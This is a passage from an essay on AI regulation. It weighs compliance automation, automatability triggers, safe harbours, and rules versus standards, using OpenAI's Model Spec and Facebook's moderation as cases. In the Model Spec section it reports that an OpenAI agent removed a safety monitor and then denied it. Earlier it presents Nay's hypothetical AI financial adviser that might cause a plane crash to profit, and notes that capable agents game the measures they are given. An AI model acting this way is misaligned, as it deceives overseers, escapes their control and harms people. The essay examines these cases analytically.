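Ohm then turns to the AI Act, which is as long as a typical novel. Teams of lawyers would need weeks to organize its requirements, but a model can summarize the whole text in seconds. Suppliers of high-risk systems must record dozens of kinds of information, such as the system's intended purpose, architecture and development steps. They must also assess their training data for bias and write instructions for the companies that will use the system. Ohm thinks language models suit all these tasks, which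 consist of analysing data and summarizing or writing text. Cybersecurity is harder to automate. Models can review and repair code, but Ohm expects firms to still need human experts for some of the work.

Ohm concludes that AI can automate every supposedly burdensome obligation in the Act "partially or entirely". Partial automation can still be expensive if a qualified person has to check the result. Ohm replies to sceptics that if AI is too unreliable even for routine compliance work, the case for regulating it becomes stronger. That may be right, but such unreliability would also make the regulation expensive.

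### Which costs remain

Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, usually worries more about regulating AI too late, while Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, usually worries more about regulating it too early. They accept much of Ohm's argument, but they argue that compliance costs have not yet reached zero, so even a correct forecast that they will is little help in deciding what the law should require in the meantime. They also expect the remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does.

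They also consider using AI systems to run safety tests on other AI systems, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), watch for security incidents and file legally required reports. Some of this is engineering, so AI agents may lower substantive costs too. But those savings would come from agents' skill at programming and testing, and would arise whether the law was a detailed code or a single sentence.

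Some requirements are inherently hard to automate. Software cannot guard a data centre or shorten a mandatory waiting period, such as a rule that a developer must wait six months before distributing the weights of its most advanced model (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it). O'Keefe has suggested that with AI's help, researchers might learn as much about a model in three months as they now do in six, but the developer would still have to wait the full six months unless the legislature shortened the period.

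Other costs remain because the law requires human involvement. Ohm's examples are scrutiny by a company's board, review by an oversight committee and consultation with the public. O'Keefe and Frazier add human red-teaming. Lawmakers could drop such requirements to save money, but the purpose of these requirements is often to ensure human attention.

Ambiguous text is the remaining obstacle, and it matters most for the choice between rules and standards. Ohm concedes that poorly drafted or ambiguous regulations will be hard to automate, and *CTRAG* (2026), a paper on an automated compliance checker, lists subjective terms and unstated assumptions as major difficulties.

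In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) measured the effect by having five models write 800 compliance documents. Half were battery passports, digital records of what a battery contains, for which an industry association has published an exact template. The other half were the impact assessments that the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data. The GDPR describes their contents in four general points and lets firms choose the format.

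Each model wrote each document 20 times from the same facts. The passports nearly always had the required contents and mostly had the same fields from one run to the next. The impact assessments varied much more. On a scale where 1 means that every field appeared in every run, GPT-4o scored 0.49 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 when the prompt quoted the GDPR's four points. Both rose to 0.77 when the prompt expanded those points into 21 required items. The scores rose because people had already decided what the GDPR's general words should cover, as they would when writing a rule.

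The models also had trouble with the precise format. Only 13 of the 400 passports (3.2%) passed a full technical validation, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 11%. Three of the five models were small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. Because a validator is a program, a firm can also find such errors cheaply and have the model try again. No program can check as cheaply whether a firm's impact assessment is good enough. The study's completeness score shows only whether the required topics were present, not whether the model had judged the risks correctly.

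### Savings at a bank

The most informative measurement of savings in 2026 comes from finance. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that reads new and amended financial regulations, extracts the obligations and compares them with a firm's internal policies. A financial institution ran the system alongside its usual process for four months, on 9,847 regulatory updates. Analysts' time per update fell from 47 minutes to 15, but the total monthly cost rose by 7% because analysts still reviewed every output.

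| Arrangement | Computing | Analysts | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | $0 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| AI system, analysts review everything (actual) | $11,200 | $37,000 | $48,200 |
| AI system, less review of minor findings (projected) | $11,200 | $22,000 | $33,200 |
| AI system, review of serious findings only (projected) | $11,200 | $9,000 | $20,200 |

The savings therefore depend on how much checking the institution is willing to give up. The system found an estimated 96% of the gaps between the regulations and the institution's policies, including 24 that the manual process had not flagged, but it missed 47 that the manual process caught, three of them critical. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the system would perform with less human review. The evidence is also limited because they tested their own system and the timing comparison involved only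 12 analysts, who knew when they were using the system. The $45,000 covers only tracking regulations and finding gaps, not changing how the institution operates.

Other figures are weaker. *RegGuard* (2026) describes an assistant for pharmaceutical companies that costs about $200 a month to run, but its estimate of the benefit assumes that staff would save 20 to 40 hours a month.

The size of the possible saving in AI regulation is also uncertain. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane 2026) cites a 2021 estimate, made three years before the EU adopted the AI Act, that complying with the Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. Compliance costs probably matter most to small firms. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier 2026), Frazier said that updating a privacy policy might cost a startup $5,000 in legal fees, when its whole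 monthly spending is around $55,000. The interviewer, law professor Alan Rozenshtein, pointed out that the largest companies may hardly notice such sums and may oppose a regulation because of its substance. O'Keefe replied that cheap paperwork would at least let people argue about the substance.

### A law that waits for the tools

If compliance is expensive now but will be cheap later, a legislature could pass a law today and have it take effect once the cost falls. O'Keefe and Frazier propose to do this with an automatability trigger, a clause that brings a regulation into force only once AI tools can do the compliance work at a set price and accuracy. They present it as a bargain in which people who want regulation agree to wait, and their opponents commit in advance to accept it once AI has advanced far enough.

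Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports certain model weights without authorization. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that would help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. The help must be substantial, either raising the person's chance of success by 50% or halving the cost, compared with using the internet alone. Finding out whether a model meets this test now takes extensive work by human experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could do the following:

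- decide whether a model falls under the law;
- wrongly include no more than 1% of models that the law does not cover, and wrongly clear no more than 1% of those it does;
- be available to every affected firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation;
- produce a summary that people can easily review.

O'Keefe and Frazier's numbers are all illustrative. At $10,000, an evaluation would cost a thousandth of the minimum spending on training, so few firms could call it a burden. But the price limit applies only to finding out whether the law covers a model. A firm whose model is covered still loses whatever it would have earned by releasing the weights abroad, and the trigger doesn't limit that loss.

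A 1% error rate could also mean that many flagged models are harmless, if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that firms submit 10,000 models and the law covers the 100 that are dangerous. The tool would catch at least 99 of those, but it could also flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about half of the flagged models would be harmless. Human reviewers would have to check the flagged models, and the $10,000 does not include the cost of that work.

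Proving that the tool meets the limit would be harder still. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an official would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. Experts would first have to establish that each model was dangerous, using the expensive methods that the tool is meant to replace. If too few such models existed, someone would have to build hundreds of models that help people engineer pathogens.

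This strengthens the main objection that O'Keefe and Frazier raise to their own proposal, which is that dangerous capabilities may arrive before the tools that automate compliance, so that the law takes effect too late. Their shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), replies that a system that cannot yet automate compliance is probably less dangerous than one that can, at least for risks that grow with general ability. But the danger begins when one model can give the wrong person enough help, whereas the trigger requires a cheap, generally available tool that recognizes such models almost without error, as well as an official's decision. In the pathogen example, the danger would probably come first, because the tool cannot pass its test until there are dangerous models to test it on. A trigger is much safer for a duty to publish reports, where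 a late start means only that the public has less information for a while. O'Keefe accepts that triggers suit only problems where the catastrophe is unlikely to come before the tool.

The clause could also fail for political reasons. The sample text doesn't require the secretary to decide, so an administration that opposed the law could block it by never making the determination. AI companies might also be reluctant to build a tool that would bring a regulation into force against them. O'Keefe expects other firms to build it on top of existing models, because they could make money from it and an agreement among competitors to hold it back would probably be illegal. Frazier suggested having the law take effect after, say, 18 months or three years even if no tool existed. Officials could then no longer block the law by doing nothing, but low compliance costs would no longer be guaranteed.

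The EU recently considered a similar condition. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to link the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards and other support. The duties would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission decided that enough support existed, depending on the type of system. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing* gives backstop dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an account of the final text by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council and the Parliament both rejected the condition in favour of fixed dates. The dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* match the proposed backstops. The rejection suggests that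 legislators may prefer a date that everyone can plan for, but it is only indirect evidence about automatability triggers because the condition did not mention AI tools or a price.

### Approved tools as evidence of compliance

If officials can certify that a tool checks compliance accurately, the law could also reward firms for using it. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could inspect such firms less often, or presume that they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. They also suggest that a statute could treat proper use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. This would be a safe harbour, a precise course of conduct that the law accepts as meeting a broader duty. The AI Act already has something similar, because developers can rely on approved codes of practice to show that they comply.

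For a firm facing a vague standard, this could be worth more than cheaper paperwork, because the firm would no longer have to guess what a court will find reasonable. But it also gives the firm a reason to aim for the tool's approval instead of safety. Rozenshtein raised this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people try to score well on it. Frazier was not very worried, arguing that automated compliance would only take over background tasks and would not reward firms for a particular result. That is true of a tool that fills in reports, but not of an approved tool whose verdict brings fewer inspections or protection from lawsuits, since those are rewards. O'Keefe conceded that AI systems may exploit a measure's weaknesses more aggressively than people do.

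The simplest way to game the tool is to leave something out, since the tool, like the online compliance checkers for the AI Act, can judge only what it is given. Marino and Lane add that some of the information, such as details of training data, comes from outside suppliers, and that verifying it without direct access remains an unsolved problem. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to firms that mislead or manipulate the tool, but a regulator must first discover the deception, which requires some of the inspections that the arrangement was meant to avoid. If the truth came out, a firm with a rebuttable presumption could lose its protection, while a firm with conclusive proof would keep it unless somebody could show that the firm had misused the tool.

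O'Keefe and Frazier want several approved vendors so that competition keeps prices low, but this may cause a further problem. The vendors' customers are the firms being examined, which would prefer a lenient tool to a strict one at the same price. A regulator could counter this by regularly testing each approved tool on systems with known violations. The institution in Guo and colleagues' study tested its staff in a similar way. In the first two weeks, 34% of analysts accepted the system's findings without checking them. By the third month, after weekly exercises with planted errors and a display of the system's confidence in each finding, the share had fallen to 12%.

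## Does cheaper interpretation favour detailed codes or broad standards?

AI makes legal advice cheaper under both detailed codes and broad standards. To see which form gains more, lawmakers have to compare what a code saves people in advice with what it adds to the cost of writing the law. In Kaplow's account, lawmakers pay for the writing once and the public pays for advice every time it acts, so the comparison is easy to write as a formula.

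### A break-even formula

Each time someone consults a detailed code, instead of predicting how a court would apply a standard, the code recovers a little of its extra writing cost. It becomes the cheaper form overall when:

> number of decisions > extra cost of writing the code ÷ saving on advice per decision

A decision here is any occasion when someone has to find out what the law requires. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a code costs $10 million to write and a standard costs $1 million. For each decision, a firm pays $1,500 for advice under the code and $2,500 under the standard. The code costs $9 million more to write and saves $1,000 per decision, so it breaks even at 9,000 decisions.

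Now suppose that AI cuts the cost of both kinds of advice by 90%, to $150 and $250. Advice on the code is still 40% cheaper than advice on the standard, but the saving is only $100 per decision. Because the code still costs $9 million more to write, it now needs 90,000 decisions to break even. Cheaper interpretation on its own therefore favours standards. A machine that reads thousands of pages in seconds does weaken the main objection to long codes, but it also reduces the benefit of a code in this account, which was to spare people expensive advice.

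The result changes with the assumptions:

| What AI changes | Cost of writing (code / standard) | Cost per decision (code / standard) | Decisions needed for the code to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10m / $1m | $1,500 / $2,500 | 9,000 |
| Both kinds of advice cost 90% less | $10m / $1m | $150 / $250 | 90,000 |
| Advice and writing both cost 90% less | $1m / $0.1m | $150 / $250 | 9,000 |
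| Only advice on the code costs 90% less | $10m / $1m | $150 / $2,500 | about 3,830 |
| Both kinds of advice cost 90% less, and avoidance costs $120 per decision under the code | $10m / $1m | $270 / $250 | never |

If writing and advice get cheaper by the same proportion, the break-even point stays the same. It rises if advice gets cheaper faster than writing, and falls if writing gets cheaper faster.

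If a machine could look up precise rules but could not predict how a court would read a vague phrase, it would make only the detailed code cheaper to use, and 3,830 decisions would be enough to repay the extra cost of writing the code. Some of the weaker models in Posner and Saran's accident case fit this description, but the two strongest did equally well with rules and standards. If a machine eventually interprets either for the same price, the code no longer saves money on each decision, and no number of decisions can repay the extra cost of writing it.

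The last row of the table adds a loss from avoidance, such as the creative compliance that McBarnet described. Before AI, a loss of $120 per decision would only have reduced the code's saving from $1,000 to $880 and raised the break-even point from 9,000 decisions to about 10,200. Once advice is 90% cheaper, the same $120 is larger than the whole $100 saving. Each decision then costs $20 more under the code than under the standard, so the code's disadvantage grows with each decision.

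Standards also cause losses of this kind, because people who misjudge them take too little care or give up something the law would have allowed. Including those losses at $50 per decision would put the code $30 ahead again, and it would break even at 300,000 decisions. Small changes in these losses now decide the result, and the losses are much harder to estimate than a lawyer's bill.

### Arguments for detailed codes

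The formula compares a code and a standard that do the same job equally well. It may therefore undervalue codes, because cheap interpretation also lets lawmakers write better ones. Small firms may well treat a long regulation as householders treated the complex rule in Kaplow's solvent example, guessing what it requires instead of finding out. If a machine can find the one row in a thousand-row table that applies to a firm, lawmakers can use the table instead of a crude cutoff. For example, they could replace the AI Act's single threshold of 10^25 operations with thresholds that vary with the training data, the tools the model can use and whether anyone can download it. The law would then catch fewer harmless models and miss fewer dangerous ones.

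Standards also benefit from machine interpretation. A machine that can apply a thousand written distinctions can probably also weigh a thousand considerations under a standard, without anyone having to list them in advance.

Codes give clearer notice than standards. A company can read a code before it acts, and its words bind the court that later judges the company's conduct. A machine's prediction about a standard does not bind anyone. A company that relied on GPT-5's reading of South Dakota's standard would have had careful, consistent advice and still lost more often than not. Notice matters for fairness as well as cost, because it is hard to justify punishing someone for breaking a law whose content they could not have discovered.

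However, precise rules can give less notice than they appear to. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes a 2013 experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. When run on the same driving data, the programs issued widely different numbers and types of citations. Anyone who turns a speed limit into software has to settle questions that the sign leaves open, such as whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence or several. A long legal code would leave many more such questions open. A legislature could publish an official program along with the code, but it would then have to answer all of those questions itself, which would add to the work of writing the law.

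By making legal advice cheaper, AI also narrows the gap between how well people know what codes require and how well they know what standards require. Suppose a small firm has $2,000 at stake in getting the law right. Before AI, it would have paid $1,500 for advice on a code but would have guessed rather than pay $2,500 for advice on a standard. If AI cuts those prices to $150 and $250, the firm will take advice in either case. Rules therefore lose some of the advantage Kaplow saw in them, which is that people are more likely to find out what they require, although advice on standards will still be less certain.

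The remaining argument is that AI makes codes cheap to write. Officials can ask a model to draft provisions, look for contradictions and test each draft on thousands of invented cases before anyone votes on it, much as Diver proposed doing with human readers. If writing costs also fell by 90%, the code's break-even point would return to the original 9,000 decisions.

But drafting is only part of what makes a code expensive, because lawmakers also have to find out what it should contain. Dickinson takes up the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that good decisions depend on knowledge of particular circumstances, which is scattered among many people and which no central authority can collect. When a technology is changing quickly, lawmakers must also guess how it will develop. A model can summarize the evidence about existing AI systems, but it cannot supply evidence about systems that no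 one has built. It also does not shorten a public consultation or get 27 governments to agree. If writing became only 50% cheaper while advice became 90% cheaper, the code would need 45,000 decisions to break even, five times as many as before AI.

New technology also makes codes go out of date. If lawmakers had to rewrite the code once in full, the extra writing cost would rise from $9 million to $19 million, and even at the old prices for advice, the code would need 19,000 decisions to break even. Slow updates can also lead regulators to bypass the code. Dickinson describes how American agencies that find formal rulemaking too burdensome turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which receive less public scrutiny. Firms would then be following those instead of the detailed code.

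Dickinson also expects the largest technology companies to shape detailed rules to suit themselves, because they gain a lot from a favourable clause while the losses to everyone else are thinly spread. This is a fair worry about any code for AI, since much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies it would govern. Cheap interpretation could help a little, because a small firm or consumer group that could never have paid lawyers to read a 400-page draft could have a model search it for clauses that favour particular companies.

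### Arguments for broad standards

The case for standards depends largely on whether machines can predict how courts and officials will apply them. Nay makes this argument about instructions to AI systems, but much of it also applies to laws for companies.

Nay imagines an AI financial adviser whose client wants to save for retirement. It is first told to maximize her expected wealth, so it chooses the strategy with the highest average return, which is extremely risky. The designers then change the goal to maximizing the probability that she will have a comfortable minimum. A more capable version of the adviser achieves this on paper, but her assets would lose value if she tried to sell them. Nay adds that a powerful enough adviser might even bet against certain investments and then cause a plane crash to make them fall. Each goal was clear but left out something that the client cared about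 and had not thought to mention.

Nay's remedy is to instruct the adviser to act as a fiduciary, the legal term for someone who must act loyally in another person's interests. The instruction is short and vague, but American courts have spent a long time deciding what the duty requires, and their opinions are available as training data. A model trained on those opinions can estimate how the duty applies in situations its designers didn't foresee. Nay argues that neither ordinary language nor a programming language comes with this much context.

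To test whether language models had learned what fiduciary duties require, Nay built thousands of questions from US court opinions. A model from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 got 27% right, worse than random guessing. OpenAI's two most recent models in January 2023 got 73% and 78%. These models are now far out of date, and the test measured whether a model recognized what the duty required, not whether it would follow that duty when handling a client's money. But the improvement is consistent with the argument for standards. If a firm can describe a plan to a machine and get a good estimate of how a court would judge it, a standard loses its worst drawback, unpredictability, while remaining easy to write and to extend to new situations.

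Such estimates depend on past cases. Fiduciary duty has plenty, but the AI Act's systemic-risk duty has had little time to accumulate them. A model asked about that duty would have to rely on the code of practice, analogies with other fields and commentary. Its answer might be sensible, but it would be weak evidence of what a court will decide.

Good predictions could even mean that courts issue few rulings on a standard. If most firms follow the same model's advice, few of them will end up in court, and the model's interpretation will become the working meaning of the standard without any official having adopted it. AI regulation also covers the companies that build the leading models, so a developer could end up supplying the usual interpretation of its own duties.

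More capable AI also helps people exploit flaws in the law. Nay concedes that greater capability "cuts both ways", because it makes AI better at predicting human intentions but also more effective at pursuing a badly specified goal. Earlier research had found that more capable agents can score higher on the measure they are given while doing worse at what their designers wanted. When a firm asks a model whether a court will accept its plan, the model's prediction is also a measure that can be gamed. The firm can keep rewording the plan until the model predicts approval, without making the plan any safer. A broad standard still offers some protection, because the court will judge what the firm actually did, using evidence the firm did not choose.

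Better interpretation also cannot make firms honest about their costs. Reasonable care depends partly on how expensive the precautions would be, and the firm knows that better than anyone else, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Under a fixed numerical limit, exaggerating no longer helps the firm once the law is in force, although it may already have exaggerated while lobbying over the number.

### How often the same question comes up

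The number of decisions in the break-even formula varies widely between the groups that AI law covers. Frontier developers are at the low end. Suppose there are 15 of them, each releases four major models a year, and each release requires a decision on whether the developer has done enough to mitigate the risks. That is 60 decisions a year. At the original prices, a code that answered this question would take 150 years to break even at 9,000 decisions, and it would be obsolete long before then.

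A detailed code could still break even at the frontier, although the small number of firms there is the usual reason for preferring standards. The $1,000 saving came from an example about routine advice, while a frontier developer's decision about a release may involve dozens of lawyers and engineers. If a code saved $100,000 per release, it would break even after 90 releases, which 15 developers would reach in 18 months. A more serious obstacle is that lawmakers would have to know which safeguards are adequate for models that do not yet exist, and spending more on drafting would not give them that knowledge.

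Deployers, the companies and public bodies that use AI systems in their own work, are far more numerous, and many of them face the same questions. Suppose 50,000 employers each need to know what to tell job applicants when an AI system screens their applications. Before AI, the code would have cost $85 million in writing and advice, and the standard $126 million. After AI cuts the price of advice by 90%, the code costs $17.5 million and the standard $13.5 million. The standard becomes the cheaper option because 50,000 is above the original break-even point but below the new one.

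The reversal makes only a modest difference, because choosing the wrong form would have cost $41 million before AI but costs $4 million afterwards, or $80 per employer. An employer might gladly pay $80 to know exactly which sentence to put on its website. As advice gets cheaper, its price becomes a weaker reason to choose one form over the other, and lawmakers can give more weight to notice, fit and the risk of avoidance.

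AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or buying goods, are at the other extreme. Their acts may soon outnumber those of any other group that the law covers. Suppose that agents contact people ten million times a day, and that each contact raises the question of whether the agent must disclose that it is an AI. Kaplow's account seems to call for a rule here, as it does for speed limits. But the saving per decision is small, because nobody will pay a lawyer $150 for each message. If an agent can check a code for a tenth of a cent and a standard for three tenths of a cent, the code saves a fifth of a cent per decision and needs 4.5 billion decisions to recover its extra $9 million. At ten million decisions a day, that takes about 450 days, so the code is eventually cheaper, but much later than the number of messages suggests.

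The result also depends on who interprets the law. If every agent interprets it before every act, there are billions of decisions. If the company that builds the agent interprets it once and trains the answer into every copy, there are only as many decisions as companies, and a standard may again be cheaper than a detailed code. A standard could also be cheaper if a machine turned it into a precise instruction for each act.

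Lawmakers can also borrow standards that already have a long record of cases. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on designing AI systems to follow the law as if they were people, so that an agent marketing a product would not make fraudulent claims even if fraud law did not formally apply to it. They point out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already refer to conduct by AI models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Such references take almost no effort to write, and courts have applied the underlying offences for centuries. The fit is imperfect because many offences depend on what a person intended, and Kolt and colleagues warn that concepts like intent may not suit AI systems.

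### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI recently faced a similar choice with its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's own choices and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also retired most of the detailed guidance on style. In an earlier version, that guidance covered formatting and delivery, including bullet points, code snippets and voice conversations. Under the new version, the model adapts its style to what people prefer.

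OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that smarter models, which take more consequential actions, need good judgment for situations that their instructions do not address. This is close to Nay's argument for standards. It is compatible with the frequency argument even though the model applies the Spec in an enormous number of conversations, because the same question does not come up in each of them. For example, whether a list or a paragraph is clearer depends on the person, the topic and the device, so a fixed rule about bullet points would often be wrong, and a model that can work out what the person wants has little need for one.

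OpenAI moved only part of the way towards standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. The red lines, which the model must never cross, are the same as before, and the chain of command, which settles whose instructions prevail when they conflict, is essentially unchanged. OpenAI therefore kept fixed rules where a mistake could be serious and where the model needs to know whose instructions take priority.

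Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, and so do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Courts face the same problem with a new standard, because a ruling on an extreme case gives people very little guidance on the less clear-cut cases, which cause most of the doubt.

Kolt and colleagues distinguish between building law into AI systems and regulating the companies that produce them. Guidance for a model can rely on things that a law for companies cannot, so OpenAI's example does not show that legislatures should replace detailed law with values.

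The most important of these is cooperation. OpenAI trains its model to do what the Spec describes, so when the model gets a vague instruction wrong, the usual cause is a misunderstanding. The model gains nothing by using bullet points against a user's wishes, but a company subject to a costly safety duty can earn money from any gap between the words of the law and their purpose, and can hire people to find it. OpenAI therefore lost nothing to avoidance when it dropped the style guidance, whereas the loss from avoidance decided the outcome in the break-even example.

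By Mowshowitz's account, the new Spec addresses avoidance: GPT should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, seek clarification when needed, and not get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. A legislature could put almost the same rule in a statute, but it would have a harder time enforcing it. OpenAI can test whether its model follows the rule and retrain it if it does not. A legislature has to wait until an official suspects that a company has broken the rule, and the company's lawyers will then dispute what the spirit of the law was.

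Advance notice of what a rule requires also matters less for a model than for a company. OpenAI does not fine GPT for misreading the Spec, so it can leave the meaning open and correct mistakes as they appear. A company that faces a fine can fairly expect to know beforehand what it must do, and its investors and insurers will want to know too. OpenAI is also the Spec's only author and can clarify it at any time, whereas a regulator has to persuade a court that its reading of a statute is right.

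Even a model may not cooperate. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Better judgment would not fix such a model, because it may understand what its developer wants and still do something else. OpenAI would need clear limits and an independent way to check whether the model has kept to them, as a regulator does with an evasive company.

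## Could machines turn broad standards into precise instructions?

Detailed rules take a lot of work to write, and broad standards leave people unsure what the law requires. Lawmakers could avoid both problems if they could state a goal and have a machine work out what it means for each person. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, call the result a micro-directive, a precise instruction for one person in one situation. They expect micro-directives to combine the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either.

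Traffic lights with sensors already do this in a simple way. A yield sign is a standard, because drivers must judge whether it is safe to go. A stop sign is a rule, because drivers must halt even when nobody is coming. A light with sensors uses data on waiting and approaching cars to choose which colour to show each driver. The driver gets an instruction that suits the moment without having to think about the calculation behind it.

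### From a goal to an instruction

In the scheme that Casey and Niblett describe, lawmakers enact a goal, and machines translate it into a vast set of simple commands for every possible situation. When someone faces a legal choice, a machine sends them the command that fits. The law can then adapt to new situations without further work by legislators or judges.

Suppose a frontier developer asks whether it may lawfully release a new model. The legislature has said that a release may add no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills thousands of people, and that developers should meet that limit as cheaply as they can. The machine would take into account factors such as the model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, how well its filters work, who will have access, and whether anyone can download the weights. A catalogue of instructions for every combination of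 20 such factors, each with three possible values, would have about 3.5 billion entries, so the machine would work out an entry only when someone asked for it. Its answer might be that the developer may offer the model through its own servers once the filters block 99% of a set of test attacks, but may not distribute the weights. If researchers then found a new way around the filters, the required figure could rise to 99.9% the same day.

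The developer receives something very like a rule, even though the legislature wrote a standard. The costs that Kaplow described remain, because somebody has to build the machine and supply it with evidence, and there is little evidence for AI. Traffic engineers can draw on long records of accidents, but nobody can yet measure a one-in-a-million chance that releasing a model leads to mass killing, so the 99% would look exact but be based on a guess.

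Private agreements may be an easier place to start, because two companies can agree on how to measure success much more easily than a whole country can. Casey and Niblett have also proposed contracts in which the parties agree only on broad objectives, and software turns these into specific terms when the contract is carried out.

### Predicting a ruling or clearing a plan in advance

A machine could work out the developer's instruction by predicting how a court would rule. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto who also ran the company Blue J Legal, is a leading advocate of this approach. Slaw's *Machines Regulating Humans* (2017) describes a talk in which Alarie proposed using machine learning to improve the regulation of human activity. One application is deciding whether a worker, such as a driver for a ride-hailing app, is an employee or an independent contractor.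 A standard governs that question, and courts weigh many considerations, especially how much control the company has over the work.

In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) cite Alarie's claim that machine learning can predict, with more than 98% confidence, how the Tax Court of Canada would classify a worker. They say they do not know why Alarie makes this claim, or quite what the figure means. Still, prediction is attractive here because the machine's goal comes from the pattern of past decisions, so lawmakers do not have to state a precise one.

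For the developer with a new model, the closest substitutes for past cases are the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act and the code of practice. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither binds companies or courts, but that together they are the most authoritative reading short of a court ruling. A prediction based on them is therefore more a forecast of what the Commission will think than of what a judge will decide.

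Alternatively, a regulator could run the machine and commit itself to the answers. Fortune's *How AI can help regulators get out of entrepreneurs' way* (2025) proposes that regulators host AI agents which businesses can ask whether planned conduct complies with the law. The agent would make only an initial check, and officials might still have to use their own judgment. The consultancy Deloitte sees a similar pattern emerging in government, where automated checks come first and humans review the riskier cases.

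At least one regulator has tried fully binding clearance with human reviewers. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, adopted a policy of granting companies approvals that made them immune from liability for certain products. The CFPB (2025) recounts that a 2022 review found its policies had failed to achieve their aims. This is one agency's experience, but an agency that regrets binding itself after its own staff examined a product may be even more reluctant to do so when software examined it.

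| | Prediction of a ruling | Binding clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer comes from | Past decisions by courts | The regulator's reading of the goal |
| What it requires | Many similar cases | A clear goal and officials willing to commit themselves |
| Effect on a later dispute | None | The regulator cannot penalize the approved plan |
| Who bears the loss from a wrong approval | Mostly the developer | Mostly the public |

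The last row matters most for safety. Suppose one in 20 of the plans a machine approves is unlawful, and the fine for an unlawful release is $100 million. If officials catch every violation, a developer relying on a prediction faces an expected fine of $5 million, so it has reason to pay for a second opinion. A developer with binding clearance faces no fine, so it has little reason to look for mistakes.

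Clearance has a practical advantage. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that automated compliance works best when regulators also responsibly automate their own work. A developer that can prepare its application in an hour gains little if officials take three months to read it.

### Facebook's rules and the models that enforce them

Social media offers the closest large-scale trial, because companies there use machines to apply written policies to enormous numbers of posts. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) traces how Facebook's hate speech policy grew from a broad standard into something like a detailed code. In 2011 it was about 50 words long and mostly asked people to treat one another with respect. By the end of 2024 it was about 1,600 words long, with definitions, lists of forbidden comparisons, and exceptions such as one for people who repeat a slur to condemn it. Meta,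 Facebook's parent company, cut it to about 1,300 words in 2025.

Enforcement moved in the opposite direction. The simplest automated filters, which look for banned words, are predictable, but they remove posts in which people reclaim a slur and miss deliberate misspellings. Later systems learned from examples that people had labelled. Large language models can take in much more context, so they may recognize an antisemitic post that mentions only "global bankers". Keydar and colleagues argue that such a model draws on millions of patterns learned in training, each of which acts like a tiny rule, instead of working through the written rules one by one. They call this "rules by the millions".

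To illustrate, they gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and three versions of an antisemitic claim about who owns American media. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech when it appeared without a source and when the text attributed it to the political strategist Steve Bannon, but not when the text attributed it to the *New York Times*. A person might defend that distinction, but the definition did not mention sources, and nobody can find out which of the millions of patterns led Gemini to make it.

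This test is weak evidence that language models turn detailed codes into standards. It used only three inputs, and Gemini received a short definition instead of Facebook's long policy, so the test mainly shows how a model fills in a standard. Keydar and colleagues also did not test Meta's own systems. Meta announced only in May 2025 that it was testing large language models for enforcement, and reported that they did better than people in some policy areas. The broader point about the mismatch is plausible, but it rests more on how the models work than on measured decisions.

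Facebook's arrangement also falls short of a system of micro-directives because users usually learn that a post broke the policy only when the company removes it. If they could submit a draft to the same model first, they would have an instruction before they acted, though still not the reason for it. AI developers could face the same problem if a regulator published a long code and used a language model to enforce it. They would study the code and then face decisions based on something else, unless they could ask the regulator's model in advance.

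### The goal still has to come from people

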